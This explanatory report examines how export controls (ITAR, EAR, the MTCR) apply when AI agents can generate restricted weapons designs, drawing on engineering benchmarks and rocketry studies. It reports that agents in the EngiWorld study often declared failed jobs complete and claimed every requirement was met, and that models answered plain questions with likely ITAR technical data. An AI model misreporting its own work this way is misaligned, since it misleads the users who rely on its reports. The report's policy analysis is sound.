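# Can Export Controls on Weapons Technology Survive AI Agents That Produce Restricted Designs?

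## What do export controls restrict, and why do AI agents test them?

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or information can go to a foreign country or person. Governments use these laws mainly to slow the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that carry them, and advanced conventional arms. People often confuse export controls with sanctions. In a June 2026 briefing, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explain that a sanction targets one state or buyer to change its behaviour, whereas an export control traditionally applies to every recipient of a given kind of item. They add that the United States and China have lately blurred this distinction by using export controls as leverage in trade disputes.

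Most of the difficulty comes from the word "information" in the definition. Customs officers can open a crate at a port, but a drawing, a program or advice can leave the country by email. Governments have spent decades extending rules written for physical goods to cover such transfers. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as simulators, design software and code. Agents add a further difficulty because they may work out a design for someone who never received one.

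### List, licence, decision

In outline, officials draw up a list of controlled items, usually described by what they can do. Anyone who wants to send a listed item abroad applies for a licence, stating what the item is, who will receive it and how the recipient will use it. The government approves the application, refuses it, or approves it with conditions. An exporter who skips a required application breaks the law even if the item never does any harm.

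The United States runs two export control systems. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" items, those with both civil and military uses, on the Commerce Control List. The Arms Export Control Act underlies the ITAR, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 underlies the EAR. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021), an overview for Congress, names both among the statutes behind the system.

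Other countries keep similar lists because four informal groups of supplier states agree on what to include. The group for missiles is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement of 35 states that began in 1987. The groups issue no licences themselves, and each member applies the common list through its own law. Because every member must consent to an addition, any one of them can block it, and Bromley and Maletta report that Russia has done so.

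### One machine under the rules

A computer-controlled milling machine, for example, cuts metal into parts for engines and pumps. If it is precise enough to appear on the Commerce list, its maker needs a licence to ship it to many destinations. In this case, the law controls a large, heavy object that somebody has to transport.

But a competent workshop with the right drawings could build its own machine, so the EAR also cover "technology", meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use a listed item. *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's export control office (DTSA), reproduces the definition, which includes blueprints, formulae, manuals, computer-aided design files, spoken communication and what a visitor learns by looking. Kolja Brockmann, also of SIPRI, explains that the information must be "required" for the item to reach the performance that put it on the list. The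 controls would therefore cover a drawing of the parts that give the machine its precision, but not a drawing of its door.

Controls on software work in much the same way. Entries for dual-use items have their own sub-entries for software, which cover programs specially designed or modified for developing, producing or using the listed item. The machine's control program would probably be covered, but the factory's payroll system would not. Brockmann notes that the distinction is often less clear, and that national authorities apply it differently.

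An engineer who telephones a foreign customer and explains how to build the critical part has exported technology, even without sending any documents. Under the *Release* section of BIS's EAR, a "release" includes both oral exchanges and inspections that reveal the technology to a foreign visitor.

The ITAR have parallel rules with different names. If the State Department had listed the machine as a military item, its drawings, plans and instructions would be "technical data". The *Technical data* section of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, also includes software directly related to the item. The engineer's help would be a "defense service", which the eCFR's *Defense service* section defines as assistance or training for foreign persons in designing, making, repairing or using a military item, whether in the United States or abroad. An engineer who hands nothing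 over may therefore still need permission.

An intangible transfer is an export with no physical shipment, such as an email, a download or a conversation. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. If a foreign colleague in Ohio studies the restricted drawings on a screen, an export has taken place. BIS's *Export* rule ties the release to the colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR are stricter, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's researchers, and count the release as an export to every country in which the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency.

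Export controls cover intangible transfers, such as controlled information sent by email, as well as physical shipments, but they are harder to enforce on intangible transfers. Authorities see far fewer of these than shipments, so they depend on audits and digital forensics to detect and prove violations, and may never learn that a transfer took place. Brockmann observes that some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

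### What stays free, and what the lists miss

Not all technical information falls under these rules. The ITAR exclude the general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. Both the ITAR and the EAR also exclude openly available information, which the ITAR call "public domain" and the EAR call "published." The University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* explains that the two exclusions share an idea but differ on how information becomes public. Under the ITAR, it must reach the public through listed channels, and newsstands and bookstores come first in the list in Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*. The EAR test is looser, since the eCFR's *Published* section also counts information posted on a website open to the public, as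 long as nobody restricts its further distribution.

The EAR usually do not control published information, but they make two exceptions, both from past disputes over software. Some published encryption software stays under control, as do files posted online that are ready to feed into a machine tool or 3D printer to produce a firearm or its frame.

Catch-all controls require a licence because of the buyer's intended use or identity, even when the item is on no list. An ordinary lathe, too crude for the Commerce list, still needs a licence if it is going to a missile programme in certain countries, under a rule summarised in BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Other controls apply to named buyers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of the Chinese chip firm Cambricon, which BIS placed on its Entity List of restricted recipients. BIS can also send a single company what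 lawyers call an is-informed letter, telling it that a particular export now needs a licence. Anthropic received one in June 2026 that required a licence before its Mythos and Fable models could go to any foreign person anywhere, as *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) recounts.

Foreign availability, the last of the standard concepts, works against control. It means that suppliers outside the control sell a comparable item. If three firms in uncontrolled countries sell a milling machine as good as the American one, refusing a licence mostly hurts the American firm. Congress acknowledged in the 2018 Act's policy statement, now in the U.S. Code, that controls by one country on items widely available abroad are generally less effective at keeping buyers from getting them. It told the executive to limit such controls to specific security and foreign policy interests.

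### The premise that control follows transfer

These definitions all describe transfers. An export is a shipment or a transmission, a deemed export is a release, and a defense service is something one person furnishes to another. The EAR also has a provision about releasing technology to oneself, but it reads most naturally as a rule about someone who opens an existing file with a password they should not have used.

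These verbs rest on the premise that a few known holders have the controlled information and that it spreads by transfer. The holders are defence contractors, laboratories and specialist manufacturers. They know that their business is regulated, many of them employ compliance staff, and the government knows where to find them. By watching the holders and their transfers, the government can control the spread of the information fairly well.

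The premise was never quite true. A state with enough good engineers could develop the design at home without any exporter breaking the law. But that took money, people and often years, so the scarcity of expertise accounted for a good part of the effect credited to export controls.

Export controls assume that someone already holds the restricted information, which is true even when it is leaked or stolen. It may not be true when an AI agent generates the information on request. The design need not exist in any file beforehand, and the company that trained the model may not know that the model can produce it. The recipient may be a stranger who has paid for access. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, notes that the rules were written for single transfers of fixed information between parties who know each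 other, whereas these systems produce unlimited output for users who may be anonymous. It also compares a capable model to a technical consultant who revises designs, finds faults and explains things to suit the client. By that comparison, an agent is more like an engineer giving advice by telephone than a drawing sent by post, except that the agent can serve many clients at once.

Developers train models largely on public text, so much of what the models produce was surely public already. But a model can also combine scattered public facts into something that no publication contains, and Just Security's contributors argue that the exclusions for public information do not automatically cover the result. The EAR definition of technology supports this view. Under one of its notes, modifying an existing design creates a new item with new technology attached to it, so an improved version of a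 published design is not excluded just because the original is public.

The best direct evidence in the article is a small test by the Law Reform Institute. Its researchers worked with an expert who used to help the State Department decide which items fall under the ITAR. They questioned publicly available models from four leading US developers about several categories of the Munitions List, and every model produced information that would likely count as technical data in at least one category. The researchers used plain questions and did not try to bypass the models' safeguards, so a determined user might well have got more. However, nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right, and a wrong drawing can look just as restricted as a correct one, so the test leaves open whether the information would help anybody make a weapon.

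### Four jobs of a control

Whether export controls can "survive" AI agents that produce restricted designs depends on what the controls are for. They serve at least four purposes, and can serve some well and others badly, so a control hasn't necessarily failed when someone gets around it.

An export control can deny a buyer an item, such as a milling machine, altogether. It can also delay the buyer, who gets a worse machine, or gets the same one three years later through a chain of middlemen. Delay matters because one stated purpose of the American statute is to preserve the country's "qualitative military superiority", and a lead over a rival is largely a matter of time. Controls can also reveal to a government who is seeking an item, through licence applications and the questions a careful seller asks before making one. Bromley and Maletta report that China's recent controls on critical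 minerals have given Beijing a far more detailed picture of which foreign companies rely on its products. Finally, a control can give legal ground for punishment. A prosecutor may easily prove that a middleman shipped a listed item without a licence, even when it would be impossible to prove that he meant to arm anyone.

Congress seems to have intended export controls to involve more than denying exports. Under the policy statement in the U.S. Code, enforcement requires monitoring, intelligence and investigation, penalties for violations, and the ability to stop unapproved transfers quickly.

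An export control can fail at some of its jobs and still do others. Suppose again that foreign firms sell an equally good milling machine. The control no longer denies buyers the technology, and it delays them by perhaps a few weeks. But the American maker must still apply for a licence, so the US government still learns of buyers who come to American firms, and a buyer who lies about the machine's purpose still commits an offence. Now suppose that an employee emails the drawings abroad. Within seconds the control can no longer deny or delay access, and officials do not learn who received the drawings, but if investigators find the email two years later they can still prosecute.

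These jobs depend on one another, however, because a violation must be revealed before anyone can punish it. Revealing violations therefore deserves the most attention when the exporter might be software. A foreign user who prompts a public model leaves little evidence that anyone outside the company could find, as Just Security's contributors point out. The older channels of shipments, emails and meetings left more evidence.

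### Four cases

Who runs the model and where the user is affect which of these jobs anyone can still do, and much of the difference depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. Users reach a closed model only through its provider's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it answers, and run it with enough computing power. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines open-weight models by this public availability and describes agents as systems that pursue goals with little or no human oversight. An agent can run on either kind of model.

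In Case A, a citizen uses a closed model from a company in her own country and keeps the result to herself. The design may be one she would need a licence to send abroad, but there has been no export, because it has not left the country and no foreign person has seen it. If she emails the file to a friend overseas, the ordinary export rules apply immediately. Until then, only the company is in a position to notice or refuse her request.

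In case B, a foreign user reaches the same model over the internet. Information now crosses a border, but it is hard to say who sent it. Just Security's contributors reason that the user is the recipient and so cannot be the exporter, which leaves the company that gave him access as the most likely one. Whatever the legal answer, this case involves a provider with servers, customer accounts and a lot to lose.

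In Case C, someone anywhere in the world runs an open-weight model on rented computers, so no AI provider handles the request. The developer that published the model does not see what the user asks, and the firm that rents out the computers may know little beyond the customer's account and bill. IISD, a sustainable development institute, highlights a finding from the report by Bengio and colleagues that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace, which affects both denial and revealing. Users also give up little by choosing an open model. *Beyond the binary*, a report on open-weight release by the European think tank CFG, says open models need only a few months to catch up with closed ones.

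Case D is a user of a foreign provider, in a country that does not impose the control. Just Security's contributors name the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek and Moonshot as developers that work without comparable export restrictions. This is another case of foreign availability. The EAR let BIS loosen a control when a comparable item is sold abroad, but officials judge one item at a time, and a foreign model can produce information covered by many entries at once. An American provider's refusal does not affect this user. The foreign provider can still see the request and could decline it, so that company and its government have the power to deny the request or reveal it.

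## What can AI agents design today, and how far is a design from a working weapon?

Export controls on designs work mainly because engineering skill is scarce, so an AI agent weakens them only as far as it can replace engineers. Its design has to work, and the recipient has to be able to build it.

Most public research on AI design avoids weapons. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme, and take the tasks from amateur rockets, machine parts, circuits and buildings. These tasks are imperfect stand-ins for a missile, but they show whether a design would work, which a reader cannot tell from a confident answer alone.

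### Amateur rockets in a simulator

*LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) introduces RocketBench, a benchmark that connects language models to a program that simulates the flight of amateur rockets. The model fills in a form, choosing a motor and materials from lists and setting the dimensions, but makes no drawings. The simulator then calculates how the rocket would perform. In one task the rocket had to reach a set altitude, as in a student competition. Accuracy counted for half of the score, and the rest depended on low cost, a gentle landing, little sideways drift and a body that stayed in one piece. In a harder task the rocket had to land near a target several kilometres away.

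After each attempt, the models saw the result and could try again. Simonds gave the same form, parts and feedback to one person with several years of experience in university rocketry competitions. Simonds also trained a small model, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

| Score out of 100 | Altitude task | Landing task |
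|---|---|---|
| Best general model, average of ten runs | 62.14 (Claude 3.7) | 31.21 (o1) |
| Best general model after feedback | 75.73 (Claude 3.7) | 71.78 (o1) |
| Human competitor, best attempt | 76.57 | 91.60 |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 79.98 | 95.6 |

On the altitude task, most of the general models' first designs beat the human's, which scored 44.27. But the human improved faster and peaked on the fifth attempt, while Claude 3.7 levelled off just short of the human's best score despite having 30 attempts. On the landing task, the best general model finished about 20 points behind. Simonds concludes that these models had a lot of engineering knowledge but were poor at using a simulator's feedback to improve a design.

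The small model then beat everyone, but the comparison was uneven because it learned from roughly 3,000 simulated flights, while the human had ten attempts. Simonds acknowledges that only one human took part. The small model's best landing was within 12 metres of the target, but its instructions included the wind conditions in advance, and nobody built the rocket.

This training matters for export controls because it required so little. Simonds needed only a small model that anyone can download, a simulator and a formula for the score. General models may be bad at refining designs, but someone with a good simulator can apparently fix that through training. The simulator is then the hardest part to get. The one in RocketBench predicts the peak altitude of real amateur rockets to within about 2%. Accurate simulators for advanced engines and airframes are harder to get, and export controls can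 cover them as software for developing a listed item.

### Professional engineering software

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. Its benchmark, EngDesign, has 101 tasks in nine fields, including structures, robotics, control systems and electronic circuits. Every task has a reference design that meets all the requirements, so none is impossible. Engineering problems usually have many right answers, so the grading programs tested most designs with simulations or other functional checks instead of comparing them with the reference. OpenAI's o3 did best, passing 34.38% of the time. No model did better than 28.57% on mechanical systems, and none passed any task in analogue chip design.

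Developers have since replaced all of those models, so the scores are out of date. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a harder test that is closer to an engineer's daily work. It gave agents 26 professional programs for drawing parts, simulating loads, laying out circuit boards, modelling buildings and preparing instructions for machine tools. An agent operates a virtual computer, either by typing commands or by looking at screenshots and moving a mouse. Checking programs then reopen the agent's files and measure them. On most tasks, an agent that misses one requirement scores zero.

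EngiWorld has 1,301 tasks, and Gao and colleagues ran seven models on the same 306 of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came first with 44.7 out of 100, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6. All seven models scored zero on 129 of those tasks. The difference between 34% and 44.7 doesn't measure a year's progress, because the two benchmarks set different problems. Agents could do better than 44.7 by the end of 2026, since Gao and colleagues did not test Anthropic's Fable models or OpenAI's GPT-6 series, which are stronger.

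Agents scored lowest in the study on tasks that required them to pass work through several programs in a set order, succeeding in only 6 of 168 runs. Files lost their scale between programs, or a column had the wrong name and the next program could not read it. For four of these tasks, Gao and colleagues also ran a version that let agents choose their own software and the order of steps, and checked only the final design. All 28 runs had failed under the original rules, but 13 of 28 succeeded under the looser ones. Someone who wants a controlled design presumably does not mind which programs the agent used, so the looser version is the better guide to what they could get, although four tasks are very few.

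On tasks that agents carried out by typing commands, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-source Chinese model, scored 48.3, nearly the same as Claude Opus 5, a closed model, which scored 48.6. Over the whole test, DeepSeek cost 80 cents a task and Claude cost $18.78. DeepSeek did very badly on screen-based tasks that required a mouse, succeeding on three out of 148. But much engineering software accepts typed commands, and someone who runs an open model on rented computers would lose very little performance on that kind of work.

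When the best models failed, they usually declared the job finished and handed over files that did not meet the requirements. This happened in 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 74% of Claude Opus 5's. One agent cut a channel into the wrong face of a part and then reported that it had satisfied every requirement. A competent engineer would have a fair chance of noticing such a mistake, but a user who is not an engineer might discover it only in the workshop or when the finished object failed.

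*Buildrix* (2026) reports results more favorable to agents. It compares them with the engineers who originally did the same work, on eight building engineering tasks over 414 runs. The agents scored close to the engineers, took a small fraction of the time and cost little. Giving them expert knowledge did not raise their average score, and sometimes limited them to the level of the method it described. *Buildrix* attributes this to the way people specify the work, which it argues now limits agents more than ability does. Eight tasks in one field make this a small pilot, but it has a human score for comparison, which EngiWorld's main results lack. Without one, it is hard to say how far EngiWorld's 44.7 falls below what a competent engineer would score with five hours and some unfamiliar software.

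Work on rocket engines brings agents closer to what missile controls cover. *RocketAgent* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for the preliminary design of thrust chambers, the part of a liquid-fuelled engine where the propellants burn. The agent plans the work, runs the specialist programs and tracks which earlier results a later change has invalidated. In the main example, its search for a workable cooling design failed until an engineer authorised a change to the engine's operating conditions. The agent then found designs that worked in simulation and carried them through to a final choice. It seems to have saved a skilled team a good deal of labour, but the example doesn't show how it would do without the team, because engineers had to approve every consequential change.

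Planning is easier for these systems than carrying out the plan. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) tested language models on problems from a spacecraft-trajectory competition and reports an "implementation barrier" between strategic reasoning and execution. Another language model did the marking, and there was no large set of expert judgements to check it against, so the finding is suggestive at most. It does fit the pattern in EngiWorld, where agents often had a sensible approach but failed the task because of a detail.

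### Four rockets that flew

Pak, Barkley and colleagues (2026), in *Rocketsmith*, built what their agent designed. Their system, RocketSmith, uses a language model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Simonds had found models bad at adjusting numbers after a simulation, so the group left the numbers to ordinary software. The model decides what to do next and calls on a flight simulator, a drawing program and a program that prepares files for a 3D printer. The builders weighed the printed parts and entered the measured weights, which corrected the flight predictions.

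They launched four rockets from a field in Pennsylvania on 3 May 2026. All four flew stably, and two landed fit to fly again. A third broke apart when the charge that releases its parachute fired late. The fourth never released its parachute and buried itself in the ground. Altimeters on two of the rockets recorded 80% and 84% of the height the system had predicted.

That is a good result for a hobby project, but the agent had plenty of help. The builders bought the motors ready-made, and American hobbyists may buy motors of that size only with a certificate from a rocketry association. The builders also designed several of the parts in other software. They prepared the final print files themselves, because a failed print could have made them miss the launch date, and they repaired cracks in the printed bodies by hand. On launch day, the association's safety officer inspected the rockets,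 and the builders made the adjustments the officer suggested. Pak and colleagues note that the best-performing rocket also had the most human involvement.

Both failures came after a successful climb. The system could roughly predict how the rockets would rise, but it was much less able to predict whether a charge would fire on time or a joint would separate when it should. The group's remedy for the late charge was for people to set its timing more precisely. Someone building a missile would face the same sort of problem with far more parts, and could not buy the motor from a hobby supplier.

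### Restricted answers and working designs

None of these researchers was trying to produce anything on a munitions list, but the Law Reform Institute was. In its test, which Just Security describes, models from all four US developers gave information likely to count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. This section is about how much such answers would help somebody who wanted a weapon. Whether they are legally exports is a separate question.

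The Institute has sensibly not said which categories it tried, because a list would tell other people where to ask. As a result, outsiders cannot repeat the test or judge how serious the result is. The Munitions List runs from firearms to spacecraft, and a model that can explain a missile part is a bigger worry than one that can explain a rifle part. "At least one category" is a minimum, so the true number could be higher. Just Security's contributors do not report how many questions the researchers asked or how often the models produced nothing, and they present the exercise as a proof of concept, not as a measurement.

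Nobody checked whether the answers worked, and EngiWorld gives some reason to doubt them, because the strongest models it tested often submitted faulty work and reported no problems. The benchmarks do check whether a design works, but only for civil objects. No published study appears to have used a simulator or test bench to check designs in real munitions categories. A government laboratory would be the obvious place for such a study, since the results could hardly be made public.

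### What the drawings leave out

Even if an agent produces a correct design for a controlled item, whoever has the design must still obtain the materials and propellants, make parts to fine tolerances, assemble them and test the result until it works. Much of this depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and example and never fully write down.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known argument about tacit knowledge in weapons work in a 1995 article on nuclear arms, drawing on the history of bomb programmes and what designers told them. They argued that countries that had learned another country's secrets still had to solve many of the problems again. Soviet scientists, for example, had detailed information from spies about the American plutonium bomb but did not test their own until 1949. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design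 work stopped and one generation of designers retired without training the next, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, because later builders would have the documents but would need to rediscover much of the craft.

The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Soviet Union also had to find uranium and build reactors, however skilled its engineers were. But the general point that drawings alone are insufficient has held up well enough that export control law reflects it. The ITAR restrict training and assistance as well as drawings. MacKenzie's earlier history of missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), describes a field in which a few laboratories and firms had the skill to make the most precise instruments.

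But an argument about hydrogen bombs may not apply to drones, because some weapons take far less skill to build than others. Manufacturers have also spent decades automating skilled work, and a computer-controlled milling machine now does work that once required a master machinist. If an agent could write the machine's instructions as well as the design, the machine's owner would need much less skill.

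In late 2026, the models that Gao and colleagues tested in EngiWorld were much better at drawing an object than at preparing to make it. Every model scored worst in computer-aided manufacturing, the step between a finished drawing and the movements of a machine tool. None scored above 12.5 out of 100 on the 16 tasks of that kind, and two scored zero. Sixteen tasks is a small sample, and agents may well improve quickly at work that consists of writing code.

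### 3D printing, where the gap should be narrowest

3D printing ought to be the shortest route from a design file to a physical object. *Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment* (Grand-Clément and Reinertsen, 2026), a primer from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines how far that is true for military equipment. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 13 experts from universities, industry and arms control.

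Even printing takes several steps. Somebody makes a digital model of the object. Slicing software divides it into layers and sets how the machine will lay them down, and these settings affect the quality of the part. The printer builds the object, and then people may have to clean it, heat-treat it, machine it and inspect it. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen say that making the digital model is critical and takes specific know-how, particularly for adapting or improving a design.

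Researchers have found that armed forces and manufacturers mostly print parts, not whole weapons. Most of the missile work on public record concerns individual components, although the American company Raytheon printed 80% of a guided missile in one often-cited project. Printed metal parts vary with the machine, the raw material and the process, and can contain defects that inspectors struggle to find, so armies are reluctant to certify them for critical uses. Advanced printing also needs designers and machinists who are in short supply, and it is slower than casting when an army wants large numbers. Someone with the machines, materials and files may therefore still be unable to make usable military equipment.

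Public sources show what printing can produce but not how much anyone relies on it. PRIF (2025), a peace research institute in Frankfurt, also calls for more data on printing's military value. That value could be higher or lower than public sources suggest.

Some of these obstacles also matter much more to a careful army than to other users. Certification protects pilots from parts that might break, but an armed group that can tolerate occasional weapon failures doesn't need it, and neither does someone launching a cheap drone, which carries no pilot. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen report that the US Department of Defense has relaxed its requirements for printed drone parts, and that Ukraine has printed drone parts and munition casings under the pressure of war. Manufacturers can already print entire drones, some of them sophisticated.

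The civil war in Myanmar is the strongest evidence that the gap between a design and a working weapon is narrow. An earlier UNIDIR report, which Grand-Clément and Reinertsen quote, calls 3D printing a key enabler of armed groups' production there of small arms, munitions and some structural parts for drones. A commentary on the defence site War on the Rocks describes the printed guns as credible combat weapons that withstand sustained use and that fighters can repair in the field. Printed guns are generally still less durable than factory-made ones, according to the primer, but that matters little to a group that cannot buy factory-made guns.

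AI had little to do with the spread of printed guns. Someone put the files for the first working one online in 2013, free to download, and the designs have improved steadily since. An agent that can produce another such design therefore adds little. Printed guns do show that for simple weapons, a free design and a cheap machine can be enough, given people willing to practise.

For engines and guided missiles, by contrast, the remaining obstacles are mostly things that somebody has to buy. The MTCR, the European Union and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods among 42 states, already have certain high-end printers and the materials they use on their control lists. So a government could lose control of a design and still block the shipment of the machine that would make it.

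### Can an agent teach the missing skill?

Tacit knowledge is a barrier mainly to people who have nobody to ask. An apprentice learns because someone experienced looks at his work and points out the mistakes. Just Security's contributors had this kind of feedback in mind when they compared a capable model to a technical consultant. If agents can provide it, MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is somewhat weaker, because the skill would no longer have to pass from one person to another.

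There is some evidence that AI agents can help with manufacturing as well as design. Pak and colleagues describe an experiment by Jadhav and colleagues (2025) in which a language model checked photographs of each layer for defects as a 3D printer laid it down, and acted to correct them during printing. The parts it supervised withstood higher loads in compression tests than parts printed without it. The experiment used versions of GPT-4 that are now several generations old, so a current model could probably do better. In a more modest example, the builders told RocketSmith what their printed parts weighed, and the system revised its predictions. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen expect AI to play a part at every stage of printing, including simulating a part before it is printed and monitoring that helps certify the result.

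This is real evidence, but it comes from a narrow kind of task. A camera can show a badly laid strand of plastic, but not whether a joint is too tight or a metal part has an internal flaw, which is the sort of defect that worries military buyers. The people who worked with these agents were also engineers. The RocketSmith team came from Carnegie Mellon University and a rocketry association, and knew what to measure and when to take over from the agent. Export controls also have to account for people without that knowledge. To learn how much an agent helps them, researchers would have to give a physical building task to two groups of novices, one with an agent and one without, and compare what they made, which none of these studies did.

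A coach must also notice when the work is bad. Declaring success too early is a serious defect in a teacher, and worse when the pupil cannot check. Simonds's results suggest that training against a simulator can teach a model to improve a design, but there is no simulator for a beginner's soldering, so there is no easy way to produce thousands of graded attempts.

The consequences of failure probably matter most. Someone printing a drone frame can follow bad advice, throw the part away and try again the next day, and with enough practice he will learn the craft even if the agent teaches badly. A failed engine test can destroy the engine and injure people nearby. Testing is also loud and requires propellant, a site and instruments. Coaching from an agent should therefore help most with weapons whose makers can easily try again after a failure, but for those weapons the gap between a design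 and a working weapon was already narrow.

For harder weapons, agents most help those who already have a workshop. A state missile programme with machine tools and a test range but too few designers could give an agent's draft to its own engineers, who would catch many of the mistakes, much as an engineer stepped in when RocketAgent's search failed. The agent would remove some of the delay that export controls used to impose on the programme. Someone working alone has no engineers to check the draft, and would still have to buy the materials and machines from suppliers who may ask what they are for.

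## How did missile controls cope when guidance became software and know-how?

For almost forty years, governments have tried to slow the spread of missiles by restricting the firms that supply the parts, coordinating through the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Over the same period, much of missile guidance moved from the rare instruments that MacKenzie described into software that anyone can copy. The regime's record is therefore the closest precedent for controlling designs that an AI agent can produce.

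### Two categories

Formal talks began in 1983 among France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a history from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Canada and Japan joined later, and the seven governments announced the regime on 16 April 1987. They were mainly worried about nuclear weapons, and they counted a missile as nuclear-capable if it could carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. That threshold still divides the control list in two.

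Category I holds the most sensitive items. The regime's official overview, *Missile Technology Control Regime*, lists complete rockets and drones above the threshold, their main subsystems (such as engines and guidance systems), and the facilities that make them. Under the MTCR Guidelines, the regime's shared rules, governments should apply "a strong presumption to deny" these transfers whatever the buyer's purpose. On rare occasions they may approve one, if the recipient government gives binding assurances and the exporting government takes responsibility for the item's end use. They may not approve exports of production facilities at all.

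Category II covers rockets and drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload, and a long list of materials, machines and components, most of which have other uses. Governments judge applications to export these items case by case. They also have to consider that a builder can trade payload for range, so a rocket that looks harmless on one measure may not be on the other.

The regime has no inspectors and no penalties. Members enforce the common rules only through national law, and each applies them at its own discretion, according to an MTCR handbook (2017). Prosecutors can charge a company that breaks national law, but not a government that approves a sale other members dislike. The United States has added its own sanctions law, while other members have taken a quieter approach.

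### Programs, algorithms and advice

Most items in the MTCR's control list, the *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), have one entry for software and another for technology. The flight control item, for example, covers the control systems, the programs specially designed or modified to run them, and the design knowledge for combining flight control, guidance and propulsion data. Another item covers modelling and simulation tools. The Annex defines "technology" much as the EAR do, and includes algorithms, training, working knowledge and consulting.

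The members' written rules have long covered know-how. Under their Guidelines, governments should examine design and production technology as closely as the equipment itself, but only "to the extent permitted by national legislation", and national laws differ on how far a state may restrict information.

Like the American rules, the Annex exempts technology "in the public domain", and it also exempts basic scientific research. Its exemption for software is less clear. It covers public-domain programs, but a note limits it to general-purpose, mass-market software, so a government could argue that a free program written for one specialised job does not qualify.

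Under the control list's definitions, a product is "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other function or use, which excludes most programs. Software is also controlled if someone has "modified" it to suit a missile, even if it keeps its other uses. General flight software therefore comes under control when an engineer adapts it for a long-range missile. But if the engineer works for the missile programme in its own country, no export takes place, and the other members have nothing to license. The same is true if an AI agent adapts the software on a computer in that country.

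The drafters seem to have understood that source code is valuable because people can change it. When a government approves the export of a listed item, the buyer may also receive the minimum software needed to run it, but not the source code.

Intangible transfers came up at the MTCR's annual plenary meetings in 2012, 2013, 2014 and 2017, according to NTI, and the MTCR named them among its "serious risks and challenges" in a 2022 anniversary message. Most of the Annex changes that NTI describes from those years concern physical items such as engines, propellants and gravity meters. This is unsurprising, since a list can describe an engine by its performance but has no comparable way to describe know-how passed on in conversation.

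### Parts on no list

A missile programme also needs ordinary pumps, valves and computers that no list could sensibly cover, so the Guidelines include a catch-all control. Members must require a licence for an unlisted item once officials have told the exporter that it may be meant for delivering weapons of mass destruction. Exporters who already know of such a purpose must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

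The American version goes further. The U.S. Department of Commerce traces it to an initiative that President George H. W. Bush announced in December 1990. Its current text is section 744.3 of the EAR, the eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*. An exporter needs a licence for any item under the EAR, even an ordinary one, if the exporter knows it will help to design, build, operate or repair a rocket or drone with a range of 300 km or more in certain countries. If the rocket or drone is meant to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the rule applies at any range and almost anywhere.

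The section also requires a licence when an exporter knows that an item is going to a rocket or drone project in one of those countries but cannot find out the range. BIS can give an is-informed notice by telephone, as long as a letter follows within two working days. A company must comply with the section even if it has heard nothing from BIS.

The catch-all is a strong rule for sellers, because it gives them a reason to ask who is buying and why. It is much weaker against publication, because it does not reach most of the information that the EAR exclude as published, and because someone who posts a program on a public website does not know who will download it. An AI company that serves its model to account holders is closer to the seller than to the publisher, at least in how much it knows about its customers.

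In a rule of 15 January 2021, BIS closed part of this gap by controlling what people do. The rule widened the missile end-use controls and clarified that some licence requirements on US persons' activities apply even when the items involved fall outside the EAR. An American engineer could therefore need a licence to help a foreign missile programme adapt free software, even though the software itself does not need one.

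### A speed limit for satellite receivers

Satellite navigation gave missile builders a cheap way to get a position fix that once required costly instruments. Governments could hardly restrict all receivers, which are now in ordinary phones, so they looked for features that missiles need and civilians do not. The Annex covers receivers for airborne use that can give a position at more than twice an airliner's speed. It also covers receivers that decrypt signals reserved for governments, and those with specially designed protection against jamming. Murphy (2017), in a notice on the regime's website, reported a revision of this entry, and the entry now names the Chinese, European, Indian and Japanese systems as well as GPS.

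Manufacturers complied by programming the limit into the receiver, which stops giving a position above a certain speed. Older American munitions rules also had an altitude test, which the MTCR entry lacks. Hobbyists who launch weather balloons have long complained of receivers that cut out at high altitude, even though a balloon moves only as fast as the wind. The limit inconvenienced harmless users, but it was easy to apply and needed no licensing officer. It worked as long as only the manufacturer could change the program.

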